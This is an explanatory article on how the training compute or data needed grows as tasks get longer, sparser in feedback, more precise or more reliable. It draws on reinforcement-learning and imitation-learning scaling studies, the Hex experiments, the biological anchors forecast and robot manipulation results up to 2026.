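A task can be harder in several ways, and some require much more extra training than others. For a robot that delivers parcels, the task gets longer if a delivery takes 1,000 decisions instead of 100. Feedback gets sparser if the robot learns only whether the parcel arrived, with no correction along the way. Serving a city instead of one street exposes the robot to more situations, and posting parcels through a letterbox takes more precision than leaving them on a doorstep. The reliability target gets stricter if the owner accepts only one lost parcel in 1,000 instead of one in 100.

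As a task gets harder, the training needed to reach the same performance may hardly change, or it may grow linearly, as a power law or exponentially, depending on the kind of difficulty and the training method.

### Longer tasks and stricter targets

Suppose each decision is equally likely to go wrong, and one wrong decision ruins the task. The constant-failure-rate formula then applies with decisions in place of miles. For a task of n decisions to succeed with probability q, the average number of decisions between failures must be

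M ≈ n / ln(1/q)

| Decisions per task | Required success rate | M needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 950 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 9,500 |
| 100 | 99% | 9,950 |

Making the task ten times as long therefore raises the required M by about as much as adding a nine to the target success rate. If M = kE^a, the training effort E grows with task length n as n^(1/a). With a = 0.5, a task twice as long takes four times as much training, and a task ten times as long takes 100 times as much.

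Small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a system can complete. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task that a system completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138. *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* argues from this that companies may sensibly pay for large training runs that barely improve scores on short tests. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that if compute grows exponentially and the error per step falls as a power of compute, the achievable task length also grows exponentially.

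Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured how much more compute a stricter target takes in CoinRun, a video game in which the player either collects a coin at the end of a level or fails. They trained networks of many sizes by reinforcement learning and took the best result for each amount of compute. The ratio of failures to successes was inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.40 in easy mode and 0.48 in hard mode. When failures are rare, M, measured in attempts, is close to the inverse of this ratio, so these powers are values of a. Both lie within NIST's usual range for industrial equipment. Adding one nine therefore takes 316 times the compute in easy mode and 121 times in hard mode.

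A nine takes more compute in the easy mode. Hilton and colleagues suggest this is because people call a game easier when a nearly perfect score takes less compute, even if removing the last few failures takes much more. Difficulty had no obvious effect on the exponents in the other games they tested. They warn against relying on the exact values, because the learning curves were noisy and some networks had not trained for long enough.

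AI agents that learn while working on a task also slow down as they approach their best score. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. The average score after time t closely followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where S_max is a ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the curve is. If β = 1, reaching 90% of the ceiling takes nine times as long as reaching half, and reaching 99% takes 99 times as long. This regularity holds only for averages. On single tasks, the agents often made no progress for hours and then improved suddenly.

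The assumption that every step fails independently also doesn't hold in real tasks. *R-Horizon* (2025) joined separate problems into chains, and language models did much worse on the chains than their results on single problems would predict. The formula can also underestimate success, because some systems detect and correct their mistakes.

### When copying errors build up

Small errors can build up in any task learned by imitation, as they do in closed-loop driving. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a network makes its first error with probability ε at each of T steps and never recovers. The chance of such an error is about εT, and on average it spoils half of the task, so the expected loss is about εT²/2 steps.

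If the network makes one error per 10,000 steps, it loses half a step on average in a 100-step task and 48 steps in a 1,000-step task. If it could get back on course within five steps of each error, it would lose only about 0.05 and 0.5 steps, and the loss would grow in proportion to the task's length. Ross and Bagnell therefore proposed a form of closed-loop training in which the network gradually takes over from the expert over several rounds. This method improved performance in a racing game and in Mario Bros.

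Letting the learner consult the expert during training can't always prevent loss from growing with the square of the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions about the task, no method can avoid this growth in the worst case. For plain copying, the loss is at most about |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations, H the number of steps and N the number of demonstrations. To keep the loss constant, a task with twice as many steps needs four times as many demonstrations, and a task with twice as many situations needs twice as many. This assumes that learning one situation doesn't help with any other.

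Under other assumptions, the number of demonstrations doesn't have to grow with task length at all. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses a learner that chooses the policy, or rule for acting, under which the expert's recorded actions are most probable. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the squared distance between the learner's behaviour over a whole task and the expert's is at most

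2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound.

This is consistent with the H² result, which has one factor of H because a longer task has more reward to lose, and another because the expert may follow a different rule at every step, so a longer task has more rules to learn. Both factors disappear if the total reward stays the same regardless of the task's length and one rule applies throughout. A car that uses one network for a whole drive is closer to this case, and a longer demonstration also gives it more examples.

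When a system learns by copying an expert, its errors can also grow much faster than the square of the task's length. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), when actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles, the final loss can be exponentially larger than the error measured on the expert's own recordings, even in tasks that look harmless. For example, an error of one millimetre that grows by 10% at every step reaches 2.6 millimetres after ten steps and nearly 14 metres after 100. To end up equally close to the target in a task 100 steps longer, the network would need a starting error almost 14,000 times smaller. This is a worst case, and a system that corrects its course keeps errors from growing.

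### Finer precision

Tasks that require more precision take more training, even if they have only one step. A robot that reaches for random points on a table is 100 times less likely to land within one millimetre of a target than within ten. If it has to get three coordinates and three angles right, halving every tolerance makes a random success 64 times less likely.

A network trained on demonstrations doesn't search at random, so it usually needs less training. With the exponents measured for a car's predicted path, halving the error takes about six times as much data for NVIDIA's network (0.4) and 40 times as much for Zheng and colleagues' network (0.188). The sixfold figure applies only to the part of the error above the NVIDIA network's floor, so the network can't learn a task that requires an error below that floor from more data of the same kind.

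### Sparse feedback

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. A task might have ten choices, each between two options, and give a reward only if all ten are correct. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences, so a learner that guesses at random takes 1,024 tries on average to earn its first reward. If it instead gets a reward after each correct choice, it needs about two guesses per choice, or 20 in all.

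| Correct choices needed | Tries if only complete success earns a reward | Guesses if each correct choice earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 40 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 60 |

Late feedback is much less of a problem than feedback that gives no credit for partial success. If the learner is told only at the end of each attempt how many choices were correct, it can make one attempt, then change one choice at a time and see whether the total rises or falls. It will know all ten answers after 11 attempts.

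A learner that chooses among A actions at each of T steps may have to try nearly all A^T sequences to find the best one. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) investigates why practical algorithms often need far less training than this. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions per step, the worst case is about 10^25 steps of training, but two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, found the best way to play in under 1.5 million.

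To explain the difference, Laidlaw and colleagues analysed a simple method that tries every sequence of the next few actions, plays on at random to the end many times after each one, and chooses the action with the best average result. It needs about T²A^H steps of training, where H, the effective horizon, combines how far ahead the method must search with how many random runs it needs. If only one complete sequence earns a reward, H is about as large as T, and training is exponential in the length of the task. If every good action adds to the reward, H hardly depends on T, even when the whole reward arrives at the end. For Freeway, H is at most 10.2, which gives about 180 million steps. This is over 100 times the actual number, but far closer to it than 10^25 is.

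The researchers tested this on 155 short games and puzzles. In about two-thirds of them, the best action at every point was the one with the best average result if all later play was random. PPO solved 77% of these games within 5 million steps, and 29% of the others. The rank correlation between predicted and actual training needs was 0.81 for the effective horizon and 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

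The theory applies only to games with no chance events and a limited set of actions. It also does not account for generalisation, which means applying what worked in one situation to a similar one. Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires knowing what every action does in every situation, and nobody knows this for city driving. The results do suggest that a new task's length is a worse guide to training effort than whether a clumsy first attempt would already earn more than a hopeless one.

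### How training methods tame exponential growth

Engineers can add rewards for progress, such as points for getting closer to a goal. If they design these rewards carefully, the best behaviour stays the same. With such rewards, the ten-choice example takes 2n guesses instead of 2^n tries. Laidlaw and colleagues tested 77 such modifications on puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid, and the effective horizon predicted much of the change in training time.

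A curriculum, which starts with easy versions of a task and gradually makes them harder, can achieve something similar without rewarding every step. The learner first practises a task with only one choice, then one with two, and so on up to ten. If it remembers everything it has learned, it has only one new choice to guess at each stage. Each stage then takes about two tries, and the whole curriculum takes about 20. However, someone has to create the easier tasks, and a learner that forgets or can't combine old skills will need longer.

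*h1* (2025) trains language models on a curriculum of simple problems joined into longer and longer chains, and rewards only the final answer. In its theoretical analysis, this curriculum needs exponentially fewer examples than training on full-length problems from the start, and works about as well as feedback on every step. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) instead raises the number of turns an agent may take as the agent becomes more competent.

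Demonstrations and pretraining give the learner a better starting point. A learner that already makes each choice correctly 90% of the time gets ten in a row right about once in three tries. Getting 100 in a row right takes about 38,000 tries, compared with about 10^30 for random guessing. The number of tries still grows exponentially with the number of choices, but much more slowly. At 99% accuracy, getting 100 in a row right takes only about three tries. This is one reason why reinforcement learning became practical for language models, which have already learned a great deal before it begins.

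Learning from scratch takes a lot of practice even when the rewards are good. For the strategy game Dota 2, Hilton and colleagues estimate that a person would reach a given level of skill in 50 to 500 hours of play. By their extrapolation, even an infinitely large network of the kind they trained would need 100 to 1,000 times as much play. They note that people bring intuitions from the rest of life to the game, and they expect the gap to be smaller for pretrained networks.

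### More possible situations: the Hex experiment

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives an early controlled measurement of how compute grows with problem size, using the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the size without changing anything else.

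Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns entirely by playing against itself. The smallest network had a single artificial neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. The networks then played one another, and the strongest also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. Jones used the results to compare strength across boards on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings gives each player's chance of winning.

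The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column, or by a factor of about 118,000 from 3×3 to 9×9. The compute needed for any improvement over random play rose fourfold per step according to Jones's text, or about twofold according to the fitted curves. On a given board size, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points until play was perfect, and a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games.

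The compute grows exponentially with the width of the board, but far more slowly than the number of possible positions. Each cell can be empty or hold a piece of either colour, so an 8×8 board has up to 3^64 arrangements and a 9×9 board has up to 3^81. Moving from the smaller board to the larger one multiplies the number of arrangements by about 130 million, but the compute by only seven. The networks must therefore have learned patterns that apply to huge numbers of positions, unlike the learner in the |S|H²/N formula, which has to learn each situation separately.

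Jones fitted curves to results on small boards, and these predicted the results on larger boards well. The predictions improved quickly as the fit included more small boards. A 9×9 network took a little under three hours to train on one graphics card. If the trend continued, an 11×11 network would take about six days and a 13×13 network about 300 days. Networks could also make up for less training by searching more moves ahead during a game. Ten times the training compute reduced the search needed for the same level of play by a factor of about 15.

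Later work found the same kind of regularity in other board games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that playing strength follows power laws with similar exponents in Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that in Hex, board size shifts the curve of strength against compute but doesn't change how many Elo points each tenfold increase in compute adds.

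But a board game has exact rules, free practice and a clear winner. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law can hold for every possible environment. In its experiments, researchers could extrapolate an Elo-like score to larger training runs, but not average reward, the usual measure. Some of the regularity in Hex may therefore come from measuring strength in Elo.

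### Spreading credit over more steps

Hilton and colleagues also measured the effect of a longer horizon, the number of steps over which the learning algorithm spreads credit for a reward. In their artificial task, a network classifies a handwritten digit at each step and immediately gets a reward if it is right. Because the task had no episodes to lengthen, they changed the algorithm to spread credit for each reward over more and more of the preceding actions. Only the last action caused the reward, so the rest of the credit was noise.

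The horizon h ranged from 1 to 256 steps. The number of practice steps the network needed to reach 99% accuracy was close to

A + B·h

where A is the cost of learning the task itself and B the extra cost per step of horizon. This is also what theory predicts, because the variance of the learning signal has one part that belongs to the task and another that grows with the horizon. Averaging over proportionally more examples cancels the extra noise.

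The effect of a longer horizon depends on which part is larger. If A is 100 times B, increasing the horizon from 1 to 10 steps raises training effort by only 9%. Going from 100 to 200 steps raises it by 50%, and from 1,000 to 2,000 by 91%, which is nearly proportional. The measurements fitted less well for the shortest horizons, and training effort sometimes fell as h rose, probably because of poorly chosen training settings.

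The experiment's main weakness is that its steps were independent. Misnaming one digit did not affect the next, and the network never had to find a rare sequence of actions. The result therefore shows how much training is needed to work out which action deserves credit, but leaves out compounding errors and exploration.

The researchers found much larger gaps between different kinds of task. A network of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training for Dota 2 as for the digit task with a horizon of one step, although the best network size grew with compute at about the same rate in both. They suggest that Dota 2's longer delays between action and reward could explain part of the difference in training.

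### Language models on longer problems

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, ran a similar experiment in which they trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning. They generated logic puzzles that gave the model made-up facts and rules and asked which one of four statements followed from them. The depth D of a puzzle is the number of successive steps in the proof. The model got a reward only for a correct final answer, and the researchers counted the training steps it needed to reach 90% accuracy.

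In every version of the puzzle, a power law fitted the growth in training steps with depth better than an exponential did. The exponent depended on how expressive the logic was.

| Rules in the puzzles | Exponent | Training steps when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| "If … then" only | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| Adding "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| Adding "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| Adding "or" and "for all" | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

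Each extra step of reasoning took about the same amount of additional training under the simplest rules, but later steps took much more than earlier ones when the rules were richer. The number of reasoning steps alone is therefore a poor guide to training time, even for puzzles that look alike. Compute probably rises faster than the number of training steps, since puzzles that require more reasoning tend to need longer answers.

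The choice of practice puzzles mattered almost as much. For puzzles with "and", the exponent was 1.33 when depth increased gradually during training, 1.70 when the model trained on a random mix of depths, and 2.36 when it trained only on the deepest puzzles. Doubling the depth takes 2.5 times the training in the first case and 5.1 times in the last. Increasing depth gradually lowered the exponent, but training grew as a power law rather than exponentially even without it. One reason may be that a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time at any depth, so rewards never became exponentially rare. Training could grow very differently on an open-ended task where an untrained model almost never succeeds.

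The models could also solve puzzles somewhat deeper than any they had trained on. With the richest rules, however, models trained to a depth of 12 or 14 did no better than guessing on puzzles about three times that deep. Training on the richest puzzles also raised the average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 49% to 60%, while the score levelled off at around 52% with training on the two simplest kinds.

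### The horizon assumption in "biological anchors"

A long-range AI forecast used the idea that longer feedback loops need proportionally more training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, partly by comparing it with the human brain. In the main version of the forecast,

training compute = F × H × K·P^α

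F is the number of calculations the model performs per second of human-like thought, about 10^16. P is its number of adjustable parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size. H is the effective horizon length, in seconds of thought per data point. Epoch AI, a research organisation, defines it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. Doubling Cotra's H doubles the compute. Laidlaw and colleagues use H for a different effective horizon, which is an exponent, so doubling it squares the factor it controls.

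Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible, so the median estimate of training compute ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 calculations. At the short end, a customer-service model learns most of its language one word at a time, and its replies can usually be judged before the call ends. At the long end, some transformative abilities may be ones that evolution shaped over whole human generations, and training them might require feedback that takes years.

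The digit experiment somewhat supports the assumption, since training needs became roughly proportional to the horizon once it was long enough. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* also finds weak theoretical support for it, because longer horizons add noise. The large gap between Dota 2 and the digits fits the assumption too.

But the same experiment also found that part of the training needed is fixed, which makes the total lower than simple proportionality would suggest. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, by one of the researchers, adds that sparse rewards, which the experiment left out, could raise the total again. The training needed for the logic puzzles also grew with their depth, nearly in proportion in the simplest case and as the 2.6 power of depth in the richest.

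The strongest objection to the formula is that, in practice, people and machines can learn much of a long task from shorter steps. Feedback takes years when running a company and less than a second when balancing a pole, so the formula implies that learning to run a company takes up to 100 million times as much training. Yet a manager gets useful feedback from every meeting and sale. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) argues that an AI able to match one second of human thought could repeat that step to build long chains of reasoning and planning. Epoch concludes that pretraining and curricula can move most of the training to short tasks, so naive use of the formula overestimates the training needed. It also considers the right value of H too hard to measure for the formula to give useful numbers.

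Developments since 2020 mostly favour shorter horizons. Language models get most of their training from predicting the next word, and agents built on them now complete tasks that take people hours or longer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that OpenAI's research and development compute and the length of task its agents could complete had grown at nearly the same rate. This suggests that compute grows in proportion to task length, but not necessarily to the length of the feedback loop, which can be different. Training methods also improved over the same period, so compute doesn't explain all of the growth in task length.

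The choice of horizon mattered more to the forecast than Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suggests. The article says the forecast predicted too late a date mainly because Cotra underestimated improvements in algorithms, and that the horizon mattered little by comparison. But the choice of horizon moves the compute requirement from 10^31 to 10^38, a factor of 10 million. If the compute available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra expected, covering that range takes almost 13 years. At the 10.7-fold growth the article reports, it takes about seven.

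## Training times and reliability in robots

Robots that walk or handle objects have taken from four minutes to several months to train. Differences in task difficulty explain part of that range, and the rest comes from differences in computers, simulators and learning algorithms, and from whether the robot practised in simulation or on real hardware. Training time is a poor guide to reliability, since some of the longest training runs produced the least reliable robots.

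### From minutes to months

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and over slopes, stairs and obstacles in under 20. They simulated 4,096 robots at once on a single graphics card. Each practised for about 12 minutes of simulated time, giving a combined 34 days of experience. The robots started on easy ground and moved on to steeper slopes and higher steps as they improved. The trained neural network then controlled a real robot, which could climb stairs, although the researchers lowered its top speed because its map of the ground was imperfect.

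Humanoids are harder to balance and have more joints to control. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained two humanoid models to walk on rough ground while the simulator pushed them every few seconds. Their algorithms reuse old experience instead of discarding it after each update, which helps when the simulation is slow.

OpenAI's robot hand needed far more practice to solve a Rubik's cube than to turn a block. OpenAI's announcement *Learning dexterity* describes how a five-fingered hand learned to turn a block to any requested position using about 100 years of simulated experience, which 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics chips produced in 50 hours. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used about 13,000 simulated years to train the same type of hand to solve the cube.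 Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the neural network had to learn only how to turn them.

HIL-SERL, the method in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), trains real robot arms without a simulator. A person first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises by trial and error, and the person briefly takes over when it gets stuck. The robot receives a reward only when a separate network detects from camera images that the task is complete.

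| Task | Training time | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walking, flat ground | Under 4 minutes | Simulated | No separate success rate |
| Four-legged walking, rough ground | Under 20 minutes | 34 days, simulated | Nearly 100% on 20 cm steps in simulation, less on obstacles |
| Humanoid walking, rough ground | 15 minutes | Simulated | Scored on following speed commands, not on success |
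| Turning a block in one hand | 50 hours | 100 years, simulated | Median of 13 turns in a row on the real hand |
| Solving a Rubik's cube in one hand | Several months | 13,000 years, simulated | 60% with 15 face turns, 20% with 26 |
| Fitting a solid-state drive into a computer | 1 hour | Real | 100 out of 100 |
| Fitting a timing belt on pulleys | 6 hours | Real | 100 out of 100 |

### Task, simulator or algorithm?

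The most useful comparisons change only the task. Rudin and colleagues used the same method for flat and rough ground, so the fivefold difference in training time comes from the task. Most of the sixfold range in HIL-SERL's training times also comes from the task. The timing belt took longest because it bends unpredictably and two arms have to work together to thread it.

Better methods have made a larger difference than that. Rudin and colleagues report that earlier projects took between 12 and 120 hours to train four-legged robots to cross rough ground, 36 to 360 times as long as their own. The comparison is loose, since some of the earlier robots couldn't see the ground and one coped better than theirs with a faulty map.

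OpenAI's block experiment shows how much extra training it can take to prepare a robot for the real world. In a simulator with fixed physics, the network learned to turn the block in about three years of simulated experience, or 1.5 hours of computing. The team then randomly varied friction, weights, delays and other properties so that the network could cope with the real hand, whatever its exact properties. With this variation, the network needed 100 years of experience to reach the same performance in simulation. The movement was the same, so 97% of that experience went into handling a wider range of conditions. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) reports that the network trained without the variation managed a median of zero turns on the real hand, compared with 13 for the network trained with it.

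The 13,000 years are the total experience accumulated over several months, during which Akkaya and colleagues kept changing the simulator, the algorithm and the network. They transferred skills from each network to its successor, so nobody knows how much experience the final design would have needed if trained from scratch. The total therefore doesn't show that a Rubik's cube is 130 times as hard as a block.

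Reliability also depends on hardware. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the original block-turning network on their rebuilt hand, its median fell from 13 turns to 2. In the earlier project, locking one wrist joint raised the median from 13 to 28.5. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but together they suggest that a robot's M, like a car's, applies to one version of the whole machine, not just its software.

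Development cycles shrink by a smaller factor than training times, because engineers still have to try each version on a robot. If each trial takes a day, cutting training from 120 hours to 20 minutes shortens the cycle from six days to about one.

### How reliable the trained robots are

The cube test consisted of 43 movements, 26 of them face turns and the rest flips of the whole cube. The best network completed 27 movements on average before it dropped the cube, got stuck or reached the end of the test, so it failed about once every 30 movements. Under the constant-failure-rate model, completing all 43 movements 99% of the time would require an M of about 4,300. After 13,000 years of practice, the hand's M was still more than 100 times too low. The hand also relied on sensors inside the cube, and with cameras alone it never completed the full sequence in ten trials.

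HIL-SERL's perfect scores are more impressive, but 100 successes in 100 attempts show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, by the rule of three. Showing 99.9% reliability would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At 4.8 seconds per attempt, 3,000 attempts at fitting a memory card would take four hours, plus the time to reset the parts.

The robot needed human help to learn. Without demonstrations or corrections, it never succeeded at any of the three tasks the researchers tested this way. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it always flipped an object in a pan, fitted the memory card 48% of the time and never assembled a car dashboard. Practice also helped. Imitation learning, in which the robot learns from people without practice, averaged only 49.7% success across all the tasks, in most cases with a similar amount of human help.

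These robots learned one task each, usually with the part already in the gripper and the starting position within a small area. HIL-SERL therefore shows that a robot can become reliable at a narrow task within hours, but not how long it would take to learn many tasks or to learn one task well enough to do it in many different homes.

### How success grows with the variety of data

Most developers train robots to work in new places by having them imitate large collections of demonstrations. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) investigated which demonstrations help most. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and tested the networks trained on them in over 15,000 runs on real robots. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. Every run used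 objects or surroundings that were not in the network's training data, and testers scored each run between 0 and 1.

The gap between the average score and a perfect score of 1 fell roughly as a power of the number of different objects or places in the training data. Extra demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. With 64 objects in 16 places, 800 demonstrations worked about as well as 6,400. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend using a new object in every new place and recording about 50 demonstrations for each pair.

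The researchers tested this advice on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected demonstrations of both in one afternoon, covering 32 pairings of an object with a place. The robots then succeeded about 90% of the time in eight unfamiliar places.

Going much beyond 90% seems to require far more training data. For the mouse task, the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, 37 times as many as the 32 that gave a score of 0.93. If the same trend continued, 0.999 would take roughly 100,000 pairs. But each curve is fitted to only six data points, too few to show whether the score would level off first.

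### The evidence from 327 papers

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for experiments that trained the same system on different amounts of data. They fitted a power law with a floor to each experiment's failure rate. Across 131 experiments, the average exponent was 0.276 and the median 0.217.

These exponents describe failures, unlike those for a car's path error. If the floor is low enough to ignore, they are values of a, with M measured in attempts. Both are slightly below the usual range of 0.3 to 0.6 for industrial equipment.

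| Experiments | Exponent | Data to halve the failure rate | Data for one nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, average | 0.389 | 6 times | 370 times |
| All, average | 0.276 | 12 times | 4,200 times |
| All, median | 0.217 | 24 times | 41,000 times |
| Unfamiliar tasks, average | 0.155 | 88 times | 2.8 million times |

The last column goes far beyond the data. Half of the experiments covered no more than a tenfold range, often with only three or four points, and the best success rate in each averaged 67%. The analysis also leaves out the 13% of experiments whose exponents fell outside 0 to 1, including any in which more data made the robot worse. More data improves a robot's performance much faster on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones. This difference is more informative than the last column because it is large and matches what Lin and colleagues saw.

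Lin and colleagues found higher exponents, between 0.45 and 0.84. They counted different places and objects, while most of the other experiments counted demonstrations, many of which probably repeated similar scenes. A company that collects varied data may therefore do much better than the averages in the table.

Sartor and Thompson are optimistic because their exponents are higher than those for language models, but the language exponents describe a model's loss in predicting text, not how often it fails at a task. The comparison therefore doesn't show that robots will become reliable sooner.

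### Tens of thousands of hours

Companies have since collected much larger datasets. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the robotics company Generalist AI trained models on over 270,000 hours of real manipulation. Prediction error fell as a power law in the amount of data, but the small models stopped improving. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) compared training sets of 2,500 to 20,000 hours and models of 2 to 10 billion parameters, and found that the amount of data mattered more than model size.

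Prediction error is an open-loop measure and, according to the survey, a weak guide to whether a robot will complete its task. NVIDIA's researchers found the same for driving. Recordings of robots also resemble one another, according to the survey, so many new hours of data partly repeat old ones.

Some teams have measured success directly. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that average success on 25 tasks kept rising as pretraining grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with a similar trend on three different robots. In *UniWAM* (2026), success on real robots rose as prediction error fell.

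### How much pretraining helps with a new task

A pretrained network needs fewer demonstrations of each new task. In one of Lin and colleagues' comparisons, a robot scored 0.90 at pouring water when its vision network had first learned from a large collection of images, and 0.03 when it had the same demonstrations but an untrained vision network. When the researchers froze the pretrained network, so that it stopped learning during the robot's training, the robot scored zero.

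Pretraining on other robot tasks helps too. Rivière and Denain describe a test by the Toyota Research Institute with 1,800 runs on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. After extra training on each task, a general model matched or beat specialist models on nearly every task. *Physical AI* reports that pretraining reduces the data needed per task by a factor of three to five for skilled manipulation with several tasks, but that results were mixed when the general model got no extra training.

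This saving is valuable but doesn't add a nine of reliability. If pretraining makes each demonstration as useful as four without it, and the failure rate falls with the 0.276 power of the amount of data, a pretrained robot fails about a third less often than one trained on the same number of demonstrations without pretraining. The benefit is larger when a robot would otherwise learn nothing. In *SWAM* (2026), a robot without video pretraining never succeeded at stacking cups, folding a towel or putting a gift in a box.

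Developers can also pretrain on people's first-person videos, which are much easier to collect than robot demonstrations. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) increased the amount of video from 100 to 50,000 hours, then gave every model the same robot training.

| Hours of human video | Success in new scenes | Success in randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

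In the simplest test setting, the success rate stayed between 87% and 89% as the amount of video grew from 100 hours to 50,000, so the additional video made the robot more adaptable but no more reliable in easy conditions. In new scenes, 500 times as much video nearly halved the failure rate, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of only about 0.1. The first 100 hours raised the success rate there by 20 percentage points, and the next 49,900 raised it by 24.

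Human video may even hinder learning when there is little data. UniWAM mixed it with equal amounts of robot data, from 250 to 5,000 hours. The paper suggests that the differences between human and robot bodies interfere at small scales, and that the network learns what the two have in common only at larger ones.

### Where transfer still fails

A small change in a task can make a robot perform much worse. After OpenAI's researchers gave their block-turning network extra training on an eight-sided prism, it made a median of five turns with the prism on the real robot hand, compared with 13 with the block. With a ball, it made only a few turns.

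Current robots transfer some skills much better. Rivière and Denain report that a model from the company Physical Intelligence folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home. An earlier model learned to tidy bedrooms from data collected in about 104 homes. In new homes, it did nearly as well as a model trained in those same homes, but it often needed more than one try.

The reviewers note that a new room may be an easier test than a familiar object in an unexpected state. Nobody had tested how these robots handle a nearly full dishwasher, dried food on a plate or the controls of an unfamiliar appliance. No robot had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations by building on its existing cooking skills. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of tying shoelaces, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. For a messier version, it used 3,000 demonstrations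 and the robot succeeded 40% of the time.

For a general-purpose robot, the most important question is how much each learned skill reduces the data needed to learn the next one. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that existing scaling laws mostly describe how a model improves before it goes into use, not how a robot keeps adding skills on the job. If each new task always takes a quarter of the data it would take from scratch, 1,000 tasks still need as much data as 250 learned from scratch. If the saving grows with every task, the total could be far smaller.

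### What robots could do in 2026

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain reviewed 14 tasks for Epoch AI and rated how close each was to everyday use. The table shows eight of them.

| Task | Reliability | Speed compared with a person | New places or objects | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse items | Over 99%, by roboticists' estimates | Similar | Many objects, fixed setting | In commercial use |
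| Delivering food | High, but no figures | Up to half as fast allowed | Small areas of a few cities | Pilot |
| Sorting packages | About 95% | One-quarter | Not shown | Works in the lab |
| Folding laundry | 95% on T-shirts, 75% on jeans | One-fifth to one-tenth | Yes, for some clothes | Works in the lab |
| Tidying a bedroom | Often fails on the first try | Slow | Yes | Works in the lab |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Often low or unclear | One-third to one-fifth | Not shown | Major limits |
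| Cleaning a kitchen | Only parts of the task | Varies | Partly | Major limits |
| Cooking simple meals | Unclear | About half | Not shown | Early research |

Robots that mainly move around are more advanced than robots that handle objects. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. Moving around also involves less contact with objects, and contact is difficult to simulate. The most successful handling task is warehouse picking, where the company can design the building around the robot.

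Slowness is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because robots can work long hours. A robot that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in nearly seven hours. In a home, it can fold the laundry while everyone is out.

Reliability is more of a problem for household chores, because they consist of many steps. If tidying a room takes 50 movements and each succeeds 99% of the time, the robot finishes without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

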